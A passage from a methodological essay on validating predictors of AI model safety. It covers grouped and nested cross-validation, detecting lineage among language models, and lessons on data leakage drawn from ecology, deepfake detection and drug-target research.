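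The best-known demonstration on real maps concerns tropical forest biomass, which researchers need to estimate carbon emissions. Two widely used maps had good validation scores but showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa. To find out how that could happen, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues built a model of the same type (*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, 2020). They combined measurements of 11.8 million trees from more than 190,000 plots into about 60,000 squares one kilometer wide. Their model, a random forest, predicted the biomass of each square from 36 satellite, climate and terrain variables.

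Under a random ten-fold split, the model had an R² of 0.53 and a typical error of 19%. When the team instead grouped the squares into 44 clusters of neighbors and held out one cluster at a time, R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 26%. Predicting the average of the training data everywhere gave an error of 27.7%.

In buffered leave-one-out validation, R² fell from 0.50 with no buffer to about 0.15 when the nearest training square was some 50 kilometers away, and it was practically zero beyond 100 kilometers. Biomass itself was correlated over about 120 kilometers, so the model had predictive power only where nearby measurements could already be used to estimate biomass.

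Two further checks showed why. A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well as the full model at every distance, and the 36 variables could predict a square's location with a typical error of about 25 kilometers. In effect, the forest model used the variables to locate each square and returned the biomass measured nearby.

Both checks work for safety predictors too. A researcher can fit a baseline that uses only each row's family and compare it with the full predictor on a random split. If the two score about the same, the measurements may serve mainly to identify the family. The researcher can also try to predict the family from the measurements, which shows whether they contain enough information to identify it.

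Ploton and colleagues also found that ecologists' usual check, which is to look for spatial patterns in a model's errors, would have missed the problem. After the random split, the errors had no spatial pattern because the model's predictions already reproduced it. For the same reason, a test for family patterns in a safety predictor's errors should use errors from families left out of its training data.

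Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev (2025), in *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling*, trained four types of model to predict where the field gentian, a plant, grows in Norway and Sweden. They tuned the models on records from 2003 to 2018 and tested them on records from 1994 to 2002. With random splits, the validation AUC differed from the test AUC by 0.112 on average, and by 0.129 for the worst model type. The gap fell to 0.029 with blocks of about 422 kilometers, the distance over which the environmental variables were correlated. It was 0.072 with blocks of 200 kilometers and 0.038 with blocks of 600 kilometers.

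The oversized blocks did worse at ranking the candidates. Across 120 settings of each model, the rank correlation between validation and test scores averaged 0.49 with 422-kilometer blocks, about zero with random splits and −0.33 with 600-kilometer blocks. The ranking results are weaker evidence than the gaps because the correlations varied widely by model type, from −0.47 to 0.85 with random splits.

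### The case against blocking

*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a global map of soil worms whose R² was 0.46 with a random split and 0.19 with a spatial one, and a map of leaf area whose R² was 0.62 and 0.30 respectively. A gap like this doesn't by itself show whether the random split was too easy or the spatial split was too hard.

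Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argued in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that a spatial split is the wrong tool for estimating a map's accuracy, which is an average over all the places on the map. Probability sampling gives every place a known chance of being chosen as a test site. The average error at the chosen sites, weighted for any differences in those chances, is then an unbiased estimate of the map's error. Wadoux and colleagues point out that this estimate is valid without any adjustment for spatial correlation. The randomness comes from the choice of sites, so researchers don't need to assume anything about how forests vary.

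On this view, independence between training and test data is the wrong goal. If the training sites are spread evenly over a region, most other places in it are close to one of them, and the model can legitimately use that closeness to make predictions. A spatial split removes nearby training sites that the finished model would have, which makes the test harder than the real task.

Wadoux and colleagues supported the argument with a simulated biomass map of part of the Amazon basin. When training sites were randomly or almost randomly distributed, spatial cross-validation severely overestimated the map's error. They advised against using spatial cross-validation at all and suggested random cross-validation as a possible substitute when researchers have no probability sample. Several later mapping studies cited the paper to justify random splits.

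In the same simulation, however, random cross-validation with clustered training sites made the map look much more accurate than it was. ISRIC, the soil research institute of one of the co-authors, also mentions this in its account of the paper, and adds that probability sampling isn't always feasible, partly because of its cost. The forest plots in central Africa were strongly clustered, with large unsurveyed areas between them, so the objection doesn't support the R² of 0.53.

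In *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022), members of the same group then looked for a method that would work with clustered samples. One approach weighted test errors according to how densely researchers had sampled each area, and another used a geostatistical model. Neither worked everywhere, and for some sampling patterns the estimates were considerably too high or too low.

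### Splits that match the prediction distances

In 2022, Milà and coworkers proposed a different answer, called nearest-neighbor distance matching. The test sites should be as far from the training data as the places where the finished model will be used. These distances are shorter in regions that are better sampled.

Their first version tested one site at a time, which made it slow for large data sets. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, in *kNNDM CV*, developed a version with k folds. It starts from two curves. G(r) is the share of prediction places that have a training site within distance r. G*(r) is the share of test sites that have a training site within distance r under a particular split. The mismatch between them is the area between the curves:

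W = ∫ |G*(r) − G(r)| dr

The algorithm first checks whether the training sites are closer to each other than the prediction places are to them. If they aren't, it uses an ordinary random split. Otherwise it groups the sites into many different numbers of clusters, merges each set of clusters into k folds, and keeps the split with the smallest W. In one illustration, W was about 205 kilometers with two large clusters, which made the test much too hard. W fell to 19 kilometers with 21 clusters, then rose to 40 with 99 as the split became too easy.

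The team tested the method on an artificial species in Spain and Portugal, with 100 training sites in patterns from strongly regular to strongly clustered. Matched splits gave reasonably reliable estimates for every pattern. Random splits worked for randomly placed sites but failed for clustered ones. Spatial splits overestimated the error in almost all cases.

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer later repeated the Amazon simulation of Wadoux and colleagues and added two situations, one with moderately uneven sampling and one in which the model had to predict for a separate region. Matched splits gave reliable estimates in every situation except the separate region. There, even the matched and spatial splits overestimated accuracy, because the new region differed from the training data in ways that no split of those data could reproduce. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend limiting both predictions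 and accuracy claims to an "area of applicability" that resembles the training data.

### From maps to models

A random split is right when the tested models are a random sample of the models the predictor will be used on. Suppose a hosting platform wants to screen the compressed models it already hosts. It draws 300 of them at random, gives each a full safety test and uses the predictor for the rest. If the 300 are split randomly into training and test sets, the test models have close relatives in the training set about as often as the untested models have close relatives among the 300. Holding out whole families would underestimate how well the predictor works on the untested models.

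If most of the platform's models descend from a few base models, a sample of them is weak evidence about unfamiliar families, because models with shared ancestry are not independent data points, as Felsenstein argued for species. The sample can still give a fair estimate of average performance on the platform's current models.

Few collections of safety results are random samples. Kadadekar's table, for example, covers six chosen base models at a planned set of compression levels. Nobody can sample models that don't exist yet. A map has fixed borders, and researchers usually know the climate and terrain at every point inside them, but a predictor for future releases will be applied to models whose properties nobody can list in advance. It therefore has to extrapolate, and ecologists on both sides of the dispute found random splits of clustered data too optimistic for extrapolation.

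Many uses fall between these two cases. Suppose a company uses the simple family-average predictor from the first worked example, and nine in ten of the models it screens come from the six known families. The predictor's mean squared error is about 0.44 on models from known families and 1.11 on models from new ones, so the average across all screened models is 0.51. Leave-one-row-out gives 0.44, which is slightly too low, and leave-one-family-out gives 1.13, which is more than twice the true average. Weighting the two estimates by nine to one gives 0.51. This is a simple form of distance matching that only distinguishes models with a relative in the table from models without one. A finer version would also distinguish siblings from more distant relatives, which requires a reliable record of how the models are related.

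The average is still a poor basis for deciding which models may skip a safety test. The error is about two and a half times as large on new families as on known ones, but new families are so rare that this has little effect on the average. An unsafe model from a new developer does just as much harm even if few such models arrive. The company should therefore estimate performance on new families separately, using a split that holds out whole families, and base its rules for those models on that estimate.

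Even that estimate may be too optimistic, as it was for the separate region in the Amazon simulation. The families in a table usually come from the same few years and often share training data or teacher models. A later family with a different architecture or a new kind of safety training could differ from all of them more than they differ from one another.

A split can also make the score too pessimistic. If only one family in the table includes models with more than 30 billion weights, holding it out tests the predictor on a new family and an unfamiliar size at once. The score will then understate how well the predictor works on a new family of small models. Following the approach of Roberts and colleagues, a researcher can report one score for all rows of the held-out family and another for only the rows whose size and measurements fall within the range of the training data. The second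 score is closer to the effect of the new family alone, and the difference between the two shows how much of the loss comes from going outside that range.

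## Finding out which models are related

Holding out a family requires knowing which rows belong to it. Most researchers start from the brand name, but models under one brand can have little in common, and models from two companies can be almost identical.

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) present a test of whether one language model descends from another. They count Qwen3-1.7B as unrelated to Qwen2.5-7B, despite the shared name, because it doesn't derive from that model's weights. Qwen3-1.7B matched Qwen2.5-7B's answer on 21 of 40 randomly chosen multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does derive from Qwen2.5-7B's weights, matched it on 32.

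Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found two models from different companies that make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in a public test, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two models. Whatever the explanation, training a predictor on one and testing it on the other doesn't show whether it works on a new family.

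### Kinds of tie

Two models are most closely related when one started from the other's weights. A fine-tuned or compressed copy keeps most of what the original learned. Llama 3.2 90B Vision apparently builds on the text model Llama 3.1 70B, and when both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) found in *PhyloLM* that quantized copies of large models stay closer to their originals than quantized copies of small ones do.

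Models can also share an architecture or a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the pieces a model reads. This is a weaker connection, because many developers adopt a published architecture but train their own weights from scratch. A shared tokenizer is still a useful clue. *M-GATE* reports how many pieces different models need for text in 30 languages, and the figures for Mistral's and NVIDIA's tokenizers are identical in every language. This suggests that the tokenizers have a common origin, though the weights may not.

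Models whose developers never worked together can still be related through their pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns language. When Yax and colleagues built a family tree from models' outputs, the OPT, Pythia and Falcon families were mixed together. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models had all learned from versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Post-training data are the examples that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, including examples of what to refuse. If two developers use the same public collection of refusals, their models may share stock phrases and gaps in what they refuse. For a predictor of refusals, shared post-training data may be the most important link between models after shared weights, but developers often don't document it.

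Models of the same brand can also differ because their training changed. In *Spectral Archaeology*, Noël (2026) measured how strongly the words of a sentence are connected in the early layers of Microsoft's Phi models. In Phi-3 and Phi-3.5, the connections collapsed when an English sentence was in the passive voice. Noël found no such collapse in Phi-1.5, Phi-2 or Phi-4, and attributes the collapse to a shift from code to chat in the training material. A probe that relied on those layers would have to work on both groups of Phi models.

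A model trained on text from another company's system is related to that system through distillation, and a merged model is related to all of its parents.

Compression can introduce similarities between otherwise unrelated models. GPTQ and AWQ both run a small set of sample texts, called calibration data, through a model to decide how to round its weights. If one team compresses every model in a table with the same tool and texts, the compressed copies may have similar damage. For example, calibration texts that contain no harmful requests may do little to preserve refusals in any model family.

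The model that labels the responses can also be related to the models being tested. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark the answers of 39 models. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Those marks were for correctness, but a safety judge might favor related models in the same way, so researchers should record the judge's family.

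### A model with two lines of descent

Some models belong to more than one family. For example, one distilled model in Tsatsos's study is based on a Qwen model but was trained on text from the DeepSeek line.

Suppose the family variance of 0.6 in the earlier worked example comes half from starting weights and half from post-training text. A Qwen-based model distilled from DeepSeek then has a correlation of 0.3 with each of Qwen's own chat models, DeepSeek's models and a Llama-based model distilled from DeepSeek. Labeling it "Qwen" treats the first correlation as 0.6 and the other two as zero. When DeepSeek is the test family, the distilled model then stays in the training data and leaks information about DeepSeek's models. Labeling it "DeepSeek" causes the same kind of leak when Qwen is the test family.

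Merging Qwen and DeepSeek prevents the leak. But the Llama-based distilled models also connect Llama to DeepSeek, so all three families become one group, even though ordinary Qwen and Llama models share neither weights nor a teacher.

A better solution is to assign the distilled model to both lines and remove it from training whenever either line is tested. For example, a 60-row table might contain ten rows each from Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and two unrelated families, plus five rows for distilled models based on Qwen and five for those based on Llama.

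| Rows under test | Related rows to leave out of training | Rows left for training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own (10) | Qwen-based distilled (5) | 45 |
| DeepSeek's own (10) | All distilled (10) | 40 |
| Qwen-based distilled (5) | Qwen's own, DeepSeek's own, Llama-based distilled (25) | 30 |

If 40 rows were combined into a single group, a predictor tested on those rows could be trained on only 20 others. A merged model can be handled the same way, with one line for each parent.

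The two ties probably aren't equally strong, and their strength depends on what the predictor measures. In Tsatsos's study, the probes' ranking carried over to the distilled successors but their cutoffs didn't. This suggests that the internal signal was inherited with the starting weights, while the new training changed what a given score meant.

### How strongly the ties show

Kim and colleagues studied 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, 71 on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and 20 that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The leaderboards use multiple-choice questions, so the team could measure how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. On Helm the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

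They then used a regression to estimate how much each shared feature adds to this agreement. On the Hugging Face data, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points and having the same architecture added 7.6. On Helm, where the architecture of many models is secret, having the same developer added 2.2 points. The résumé ratings showed no clear developer effect, but the estimate is imprecise because there were only 20 models.

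These effects look small next to the 97% agreement between the two Llama models. A single developer's models include both direct descendants and models trained separately, so the average effect of sharing a developer understates the effect of sharing weights.

On Helm, agreement between two models was 13.5 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, about six times the effect of sharing a developer. Grouping models by developer therefore doesn't remove the similarity between strong models from different companies.

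Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a stricter measure. It builds on an older one, which takes the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong and corrects it for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each 90% accurate and err independently, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If the observed agreement is 91%, the similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

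They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Excluding pairs from the same developer was meant to remove the effects of distillation and continued training, but it would not exclude a model distilled from another company's system, so undisclosed ties could explain part of the trend. A preliminary analysis also suggested that a different architecture may not be enough to make a model's errors different.

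All these results concern knowledge and reasoning questions. Some of the agreement comes from flawed questions or answer keys rather than model error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer. In six, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions are rare, so they probably explain little of the average agreement.

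The rescoring in *M-GATE*, described earlier, shows that related models also share weaknesses in grammar. The xAI result is the most telling. The company's panel model isn't on the leaderboard, so the whole effect comes from two relatives, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, which weren't used to choose the test sentences. Three of the five families showed shared weaknesses, including Meta's, whose scores rose by 0.12. The other two showed almost none, as Google's scores rose by only 0.02 and OpenAI's fell by 0.01.

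### Recovering a missing lineage

Documentation is the easiest place to look. A model's page on Hugging Face may name its parent, and its configuration files show the architecture and tokenizer. Documentation may also be the only practical source for some ties, such as shared calibration texts used in compression. But it is often incomplete, and a developer who has trained on a competitor's outputs may choose not to disclose it.

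For open models, researchers can compare the weights. Fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, so a fine-tuned model and its parent have similar numbers in the same positions. Two models trained from separate random starting points don't, even if they share an architecture. The comparison requires both sets of weights in a matching layout, and it can't identify a distilled model's teacher.

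Other internal measurements may reflect something other than descent. Noël sorted nine models into three classes using two cutoffs on a single number from the second layer, and all nine were classified correctly. However, Llama and Mistral share a class, and Google's Gemma, tested later, fell into the same class as Qwen. The number seems to reflect how developers trained the models rather than which model came from which, and Noël warns against treating the result as a general method of attribution.

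When only a model's outputs are available, researchers can use a provenance test. Companies want such tests to catch unlicensed copies of their models, so the tests detect only a narrow kind of relationship. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) calls a model "derived" if it was made by further training or quantizing a base model instead of training from scratch.

Zhang and colleagues' test starts with 3,000 exam questions. It keeps those that the original model gets wrong, with the same wrong answer consistently given when the options are reordered and a different answer given by an unrelated model. The 40 best questions form the original's fingerprint. The suspect model then answers them, and its score is the share of its answers that match the original's. Preparing a fingerprint takes about four and a half minutes, and checking a suspect takes 38 seconds.

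The evaluation of this test covered 56 models in seven groups that included fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled versions. The AUC for separating related from unrelated pairs was 0.967. At a cutoff that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs, the test identified 88% of related ones. These figures are averages over all types of descendant, so they may not hold for distilled models alone.

Four earlier tests scored between 0.52 and 0.67 on the same models, in large part because many comparisons gave the original model raw text and the suspect model text wrapped in chat formatting. When both models received raw text, one of the earlier tests, which compares the models' next words, reached 0.988, slightly above Zhang and colleagues' 0.965. A researcher who can run every model in the table can control the format, so the older test may do just as well.

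*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses a different trace, the order in which a model saw its training data. Models tend to remember text from late in training better than text from early on. If the original model saw its training examples in random order, and a suspect model's memory of them follows that order, then either the suspect derives from the original or the match is due to chance. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, the probability of such a match by chance was at most about one in 100 million. The method needs the original's training order, which few developers publish.

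Yax and colleagues' method doesn't need a suspected parent. It gives every model the same 128 unfinished snippets of text, samples 32 continuations of each and compares the first four characters. For two models with continuation probabilities P₁ and P₂, the similarity is

S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

with each sum running over all snippets and continuations. The distance between the models is −log S, and a standard algorithm from genetics turns the distances into a tree. This takes 4,096 short queries per model.

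The method reconstructed the known relations among five descendants of Mistral 7B when it used mathematical snippets. When it used snippets of code, it got the branches right but misplaced the root. It mostly recovered the families across 111 open and 45 closed models, apart from mix-ups like the one involving Common Crawl. It has trouble with chat services, which add hidden text to each prompt, and it places ancestor models at the tips of the tree beside their descendants. A tree also has no natural place for a merged or distilled model with two parents.

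The distances can help predict models' benchmark scores as well as their ancestry. Yax and colleagues used them to predict scores on six benchmarks, holding out one family at a time because scores within a family are correlated. Predicted and true scores had an average correlation of 0.68, so similarities between models from different families can still help a predictor.

Clustering models by their errors may need no new queries if someone has published the models' answers to each question. Bradley did this for 37 models and more than 12,000 questions. For each pair of models, he counted matching wrong answers and compared the count with what independent guessing would produce. The clusters roughly followed the families, with Anthropic's models in one and most Llama models in another. Llama 3 70B Instruct was separate from all the other models, including its own base model. The shape of the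 clustering tree changed with the algorithm, and Bradley advises against reading it too precisely.

The same approach works on safety data. Researchers who have tested every model on the same harmful prompts can check which models fail on the same ones. Unlike a comparison on exam questions, this measures how similar the models are on the outcome the predictor is supposed to estimate.

### From ties to groups

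Provenance tests are usually designed to avoid false accusations, because wrongly claiming that a company copied a model can lead to a lawsuit. In validation, failing to detect that two models are related is the worse mistake, and the earlier worked example shows how much worse it is.

In the six-family example, missing a relationship between two families distorts the error estimate much more than merging two unrelated ones. Suppose two families are really one. If the researcher doesn't notice and holds them out separately, a predictor can match the held-out family to its twin in the training data and predict the twin's average, giving a mean squared error of 0.44. Holding out both together would give the correct figure, 1.16. If the two families are in fact unrelated, the correct figure is 1.13, and merging them raises the estimate only to 1.16, because the predictor trains on four families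 instead of five.

This is a reason to merge groups when in doubt, and to use a lower cutoff for relatedness than a legal claim would require. A person still needs to check automatic merges. Thirty unrelated models form 435 pairs, so a test with a 1% false-positive rate would produce about four false links, and a lower cutoff would produce more. A chain of such links can join several families.

Merging also can't continue until no ties remain. None of the 666 pairs in Bradley's data looked independent, so requiring independence would put every model in one group and leave nothing to test on. Whether to merge two families should depend on whether the next family will have the same tie to those in the table. Almost any new model will have learned from public web text, so two families that share only that can stay separate. If the claim is about models trained from scratch, a new developer's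 model won't have started from Qwen weights, so all the models that did belong in one group. If the claim also covers new models built on Qwen, this reason for grouping the table's Qwen-based models no longer applies.

A researcher can list each row's known ties, marking gaps as unknown, and start with one group per developer line. The researcher then merges groups that have a strong tie and assigns each model with two parents to both parents' groups. All this should happen before anyone sees the predictor's scores, because knowing them may bias the researcher toward the grouping that gives the best result. The researcher then repeats the whole analysis with coarser and finer groups.

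*Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection* (Collins, Li and Nguyen, 2026) shows what this can uncover. It uses four detectors of faked video and 22 data sets, some of which reuse the same genuine footage. One way to combine the detectors is to average their scores. More elaborate ways are routing, which decides for each video which detectors to trust, and training a new classifier on the detectors' internal features.

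| Videos held out together | Routing minus plain average | Feature classifier minus weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +0.36 | +3.71 |
| One data set | +0.16 | +1.19 |
| One family of data sets | −0.07 | +0.28 |

The figures are AUC differences in percentage points. Both elaborate methods look better under the finer splits, but neither has a statistically significant advantage when whole families are held out. When the training data includes related footage, the methods could benefit from having seen the same people before.

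Collins and colleagues also varied how they defined the families. Their main analysis used 12. They merged a borderline data set into another family to make 11, and split two families to make 14. Routing had no significant advantage under any of these definitions. A simpler improvement, weighting each detector by its past accuracy, beat the plain average by 0.23 to 0.27 points under all three. It also held up under random splits, which makes it much more credible than a gain that depends on how the families are defined.

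The team's first grouping wrongly treated one data set as a family of its own. A later audit found that it shared 48 genuine videos with another. With the faulty grouping, one of three runs showed a significant gain of 0.96 points for the feature classifier. After the correction, the gain in that run fell to 0.70 points and was no longer significant. The two data sets had different names, and the team found the overlap only when they compared the videos.

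## Splitting the data and fitting the predictor without leakage

Once every row has a group, the main rule is that nothing the researcher fits, chooses or adjusts may depend on the test family. Building a predictor involves many small decisions, such as how to fill in missing values and where to set the cutoff. Any of them can let information about the test family into training, which statisticians call leakage.

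### The procedure

For a predictor that must work on a new family, the procedure has eight steps.

1. Assign each row to a group, and record any strong ties it has to other groups.
2. Hold out one family, and drop any other rows that are closely related to it.
3. Among the remaining families, hold out each one in turn. For every candidate setting, such as the number of signals to use, fit the whole predictor on the others and score the family left out.
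4. Pick the setting with the best average score, and set the cutoff using the same held-out predictions.
5. Fit the predictor again on all the remaining families with that setting. Start from the raw data, so that filling in missing values, scaling, choosing signals and fitting weights all use these families only.
6. Apply the predictor and its cutoff to the held-out family once, and save the results.
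7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until every family has served as the test set.
8. Run steps 3 to 5 on all the families to produce the predictor that people will use.

Each round may produce different signals and weights, so the saved results measure how well the whole procedure works on a new family, not how well one set of weights does.

Even filling in a missing value can leak information from the test data. Korkmaz gives an example in *bioLeak*, a guide to software for biomedical data. The known training values are 1, 2 and 4, so a researcher who fills gaps with the training median would use 2. If the test data contain a 5 and the researcher takes the median of the training and test values together, the gap is filled with 3 instead.

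The cutoff comes from held-out predictions because a predictor usually separates its own training rows too well.

The inner loop makes this nested cross-validation. *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026) describes a version that runs every step of preprocessing and selection inside the outer training data. It calculates the number of fits by multiplying the outer rounds, inner rounds and settings. With four families and 20 settings, that is 4 × 3 × 20 = 240 fits, plus four final ones, which is quick for a table with a few dozen rows. The main limit is the number of families, because each inner fit trains on only two of the four and each setting is judged on only three scores. A short list of candidate settings, or settings fixed in advance, is probably safer than a long search.

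The inner loop also has to hold out whole families. If it splits rows at random, tuning will favor settings that help the predictor recognize families, and the outer test will then score a badly tuned predictor. *mlr3spatiotempcv* (Schratz, Becker and colleagues, 2024), a paper on software for spatial data, also advises using the same kind of split in both loops.

*Nonseparable Dyadic Regression* (2023) measured how ignoring related rows during tuning affects prediction error. In its simulation, each row describes a pair of individuals, so two rows are related if they share a member. Cross-validation was used to choose the bandwidth, which controls how wide a range of data the method averages for each prediction. With 50 individuals, the best possible bandwidth was 0.382 on average. Cross-validation that removed only the test pair from the training data chose 0.183, which made the predictor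 too flexible, and its squared error was 0.0086. Cross-validation that also removed every pair sharing a member with the test pair chose 0.381, and the error fell to 0.0060. When the rows were independent, both methods chose the same bandwidth.

### Ways to form the folds

| Method | What it does | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-family-out | Tests each family on its own | Few families, or a need to see each family's result | Noisy scores for small families |
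| Grouped k-fold | Puts several whole families in each fold | Dozens of families | Trains on fewer families |
| Stratified grouped folds | Also gives each fold a similar share of unsafe rows | Many families but few unsafe rows | Can't help if one family has all the unsafe rows |
| Buffer | Adds to any of these by dropping close relatives of the test rows from training | Distilled or merged models that connect families | Shrinks the training data |

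With 30 families, leave-one-family-out needs 30 rounds and trains on 29 families each time. Five grouped folds need only five rounds and train on 24 families, which is close to 29. With four families, two grouped folds would train on only two families each time, so leave-one-family-out is the better choice.

Stratification matters because AUC is undefined for a test set without unsafe rows. Suppose there are 12 families of ten rows, and four families have three unsafe rows each while the other eight have none. If a researcher randomly splits the families into four folds of three, there is an 84% chance that at least one fold has no unsafe rows. Korkmaz's software stratifies by the majority label of each group, which wouldn't help here because all 12 families are mostly safe. The researcher should balance the number of unsafe rows across folds instead.

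A buffer around the test set keeps related models out of the training data when the group labels miss them. Its width can be the distance over which a predictor's errors remain correlated, as Schratz and colleagues describe for maps. For AI models, output similarity can serve as the measure of distance.

In drug research, a predictor's measured error can rise when close relatives are kept on the same side of the split. *PCIM-DTA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) predicted how strongly drugs bind to proteins, using a data set of 68 drugs and 442 proteins. Its squared error was 0.253 for drugs absent from the training data, and 0.309 when the split also kept drugs with the same core structure together.

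The effect was larger in *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction*, which re-tested four tools that predict which molecules an enzyme acts on. On the original split, their AUCs were between 0.93 and 0.96. The AUC of one tool, ProSmith, fell to 0.79 on molecules absent from the training data, and to 0.56 when the test set also excluded molecules similar to those in training. All four tools scored between 0.52 and 0.55, barely better than guessing, when the test set excluded both molecules and enzymes similar to those in training.

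If a safety predictor's score falls sharply when a buffer removes a few distilled or merged models from the training set, those models probably leaked information about the test family. The researcher should compare this drop with the effect of removing the same number of unrelated rows, because a smaller training set can itself lower the score.

Software can confirm that no group appears on both sides of a split. Korkmaz's package counts the shared labels in each fold and stops with an error if it finds any, but it can only check the columns the researcher has recorded.

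### Families crossed with quantization schemes

Korkmaz's package can also enforce two groupings at once. It assigns folds by one column, then drops every training row that shares a value with the test rows in a second column. This fails for a typical table of compressed models, in which every family appears under every compression scheme. If the test set is one whole family, its rows cover all the schemes, so no training rows are left.

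The solution is to treat the data as a grid, with families as rows and schemes as columns, and test one part at a time. Suppose there are four families and eight schemes, with one compressed model for each combination, or 32 in all. Holding out one family and one scheme leaves 21 models, from three families under seven schemes.

| What the researcher holds out | Models left for training | Models held out |
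|---|---|---|
| One model | 31 | 1 |
| One scheme | 28 | 4 |
| One family | 24 | 8 |
| One family and one scheme | 21 | 11 |

Of the 11 models in the last case, seven belong to the new family but use known schemes, three use the new scheme but belong to known families, and one is new in both respects. To also test a model whose family and scheme are both known but whose combination of the two is missing from the training data, the researcher holds out one more model and trains on the remaining 20. The same fitted predictor can then score all four kinds of model, so differences between them don't come from different amounts of training data. Repeating this for all 32 combinations of family and scheme tests each model once as the one that is new in both respects.

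The training data shrink quickly. An inner loop that starts from 21 models and also holds out one family and one scheme has only 2 × 6 = 12 models to fit on. If three of the eight schemes are close variants of one format, the researcher should hold them out together, which leaves 3 × 5 = 15 models for the outer fit.

Other fields use the same design. *TWICE* (2026) predicts wages from data that link workers to firms. It divides workers and firms into five blocks each, which gives 25 test cells. For each cell, it trains without any row that involves a worker or firm from that cell's blocks. *Refactor Analysis* (2026) formally distinguishes two ways to hold out data from a table of people's answers to test questions. Holding out single answers estimates how well a method predicts known people's missing answers to known questions, while holding out people and questions together estimates how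 well it predicts new people's answers to new questions.

Research on predicting which proteins interact shows how much the distinction matters. In *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions* (2012), Park and Marcotte divided test pairs by whether both proteins, one or neither appeared in the training data. In ordinary cross-validation, both proteins appeared in the training data for more than 99% of test pairs. Among all 240.8 million possible pairs of human proteins, they estimated that both would appear for only 19.2%, one for 49.2% and neither for 31.6%.

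*Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* lists test scores for seven prediction methods. On the human data, one method that compares short stretches of protein sequence had an AUC of 0.81 in ordinary cross-validation. Its AUC was also 0.81 for pairs with two known proteins, but 0.61 for pairs with one and 0.58 for pairs with none. Weighting these last three scores by each group's share of all human pairs gives an AUC of about 0.64, which is much closer to guessing (0.5) than the ordinary cross-validation score is.

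This was partly because some proteins appeared more often among the interacting pairs than among the others, so a method could succeed by learning which proteins were common in each set. Park and Marcotte built a second version of the data that suppressed this shortcut. The same method's AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.65 for pairs of known proteins but hardly changed for pairs of new proteins, at 0.57. A safety predictor can use a similar shortcut if some families are mostly unsafe and some schemes do damage in most families.

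Drug research is a closer parallel to compressed models, because drugs and proteins are different kinds of thing, as are model families and compression schemes. Researchers there call a test on a new drug or protein a "cold start". *Toward more realistic drug–target interaction predictions* (Pahikkala, Airola and colleagues, 2014) measured performance on all four kinds of test cell using the concordance index, which extends AUC from two classes to a range of binding strengths.

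| Test pairs | 68 drugs, 442 proteins | 1,421 drugs, 156 proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Known drug, known protein | 0.883 | 0.793 |
| New drug, known protein | 0.748 | 0.736 |
| Known drug, new protein | 0.861 | 0.666 |
| New drug, new protein | 0.670 | 0.592 |

In both data sets, the larger loss came from the side with fewer examples. New drugs were hard to predict when the table had only 68 drugs, and new proteins were hard when it had only 156 proteins. This pattern would make new families harder than new schemes in a table of four families and eight schemes, but it isn't reliable. Zhou and colleagues used a newer method on the same set of 68 drugs and 442 proteins and found new proteins (squared error 0.286) slightly harder than new drugs (0.253). The error was 0.188 when the drug and protein were both known and 0.334 when both were new.

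Some of the loss in the doubly new case may come from the smaller training set. Pahikkala and colleagues divided drugs and proteins into three parts each for that test, so they trained on four ninths of the table, compared with four fifths for the other three tests. Scoring all four kinds of cell with one fitted predictor avoids this problem.

Pahikkala and colleagues also found that predictions for new drugs were no better than guessing when the method had no information about how similar the drugs were. Similarly, a safety predictor that is given only the name of a quantization scheme can learn the average damage done by GPTQ and AWQ, but it has no information about a new format. It needs measurements that exist for any scheme, such as the number of bits per weight or the change in a model's outputs after compression.

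Park and Marcotte recommended a separate score for each kind of test pair, which means four scores for drug-protein pairs. The same advice applies to pairs of families and schemes, since an average over all pairs mostly reflects the most common kind.

### Leaks that survive a correct outer split

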